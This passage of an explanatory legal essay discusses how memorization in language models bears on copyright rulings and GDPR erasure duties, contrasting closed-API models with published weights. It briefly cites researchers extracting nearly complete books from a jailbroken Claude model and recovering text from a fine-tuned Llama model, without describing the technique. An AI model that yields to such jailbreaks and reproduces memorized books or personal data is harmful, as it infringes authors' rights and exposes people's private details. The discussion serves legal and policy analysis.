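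Liu and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning results undermine a key premise of the fair-use rulings, because the safeguards that courts relied on can fail. This goes a little too far for *Bartz*, where the plaintiffs did not challenge the safeguards. But the argument could matter in later cases, because plaintiffs can now cite the nearly complete books that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from a jailbroken Claude model, evidence the *Bartz* court did not have.

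A developer could reply that hardly anyone will jailbreak a chatbot to read a novel they could buy or borrow. This is a good argument about lost sales, but it is weaker when a tuned model copies passages by accident. Both fair-use rulings come from trial courts and don't bind other judges, so the legal value of a filter may change with the evidence about filters.

### How access changes the duty

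A developer whose model is behind a closed API can filter out the woman's address today, leave the pages out of the next training run and then retire the old model. CNIL's guidance allows this when immediate retraining is disproportionate. For copyright, the American rulings give a developer good reason to keep an effective filter, but after the Munich judgment, a filter alone may not be enough in Germany.

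The filter stops helping once the developer publishes the weights. The EDPB expects stronger tests for a public model, because nobody knows how many people will use it or what methods they will try on it. If the model contains the woman's address, everyone who downloads it receives her data. If it contains a song lyric in the sense of the Munich judgment, each download presumably makes another copy.

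The London judgment would protect a developer whose model has not stored the work. In the US, an open-weight developer can't rely, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*, on software between the model and its users. Meta could instead point out that Llama itself had not reproduced more than 50 words. But that defense depends on the model and the books. Liu and colleagues recovered far more text from a Llama model after fine-tuning, and they cite research that found whole books memorized in some open-weight models. It is unclear how much the courts will count against a developer when other people have altered its model.

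Deleting data from a model doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, but the developer may still have duties concerning those copies. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a controller that made personal data public and must erase it has to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends keeping records of who downloaded a dataset, and suggests that a model's provider contractually require users to switch to updated versions. Neither measure will reach everyone with a copy if people can download the model anonymously and pass it on.

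A company that runs the old version is responsible for its own use of any personal data in it. If it ignores a notice, the woman can complain about that company as well. She cannot do the same about a person who runs the model at home for purely private purposes, because the GDPR does not cover such use. Her former partner could therefore keep an old copy and ask it for her address, and the GDPR would not require him to delete it.
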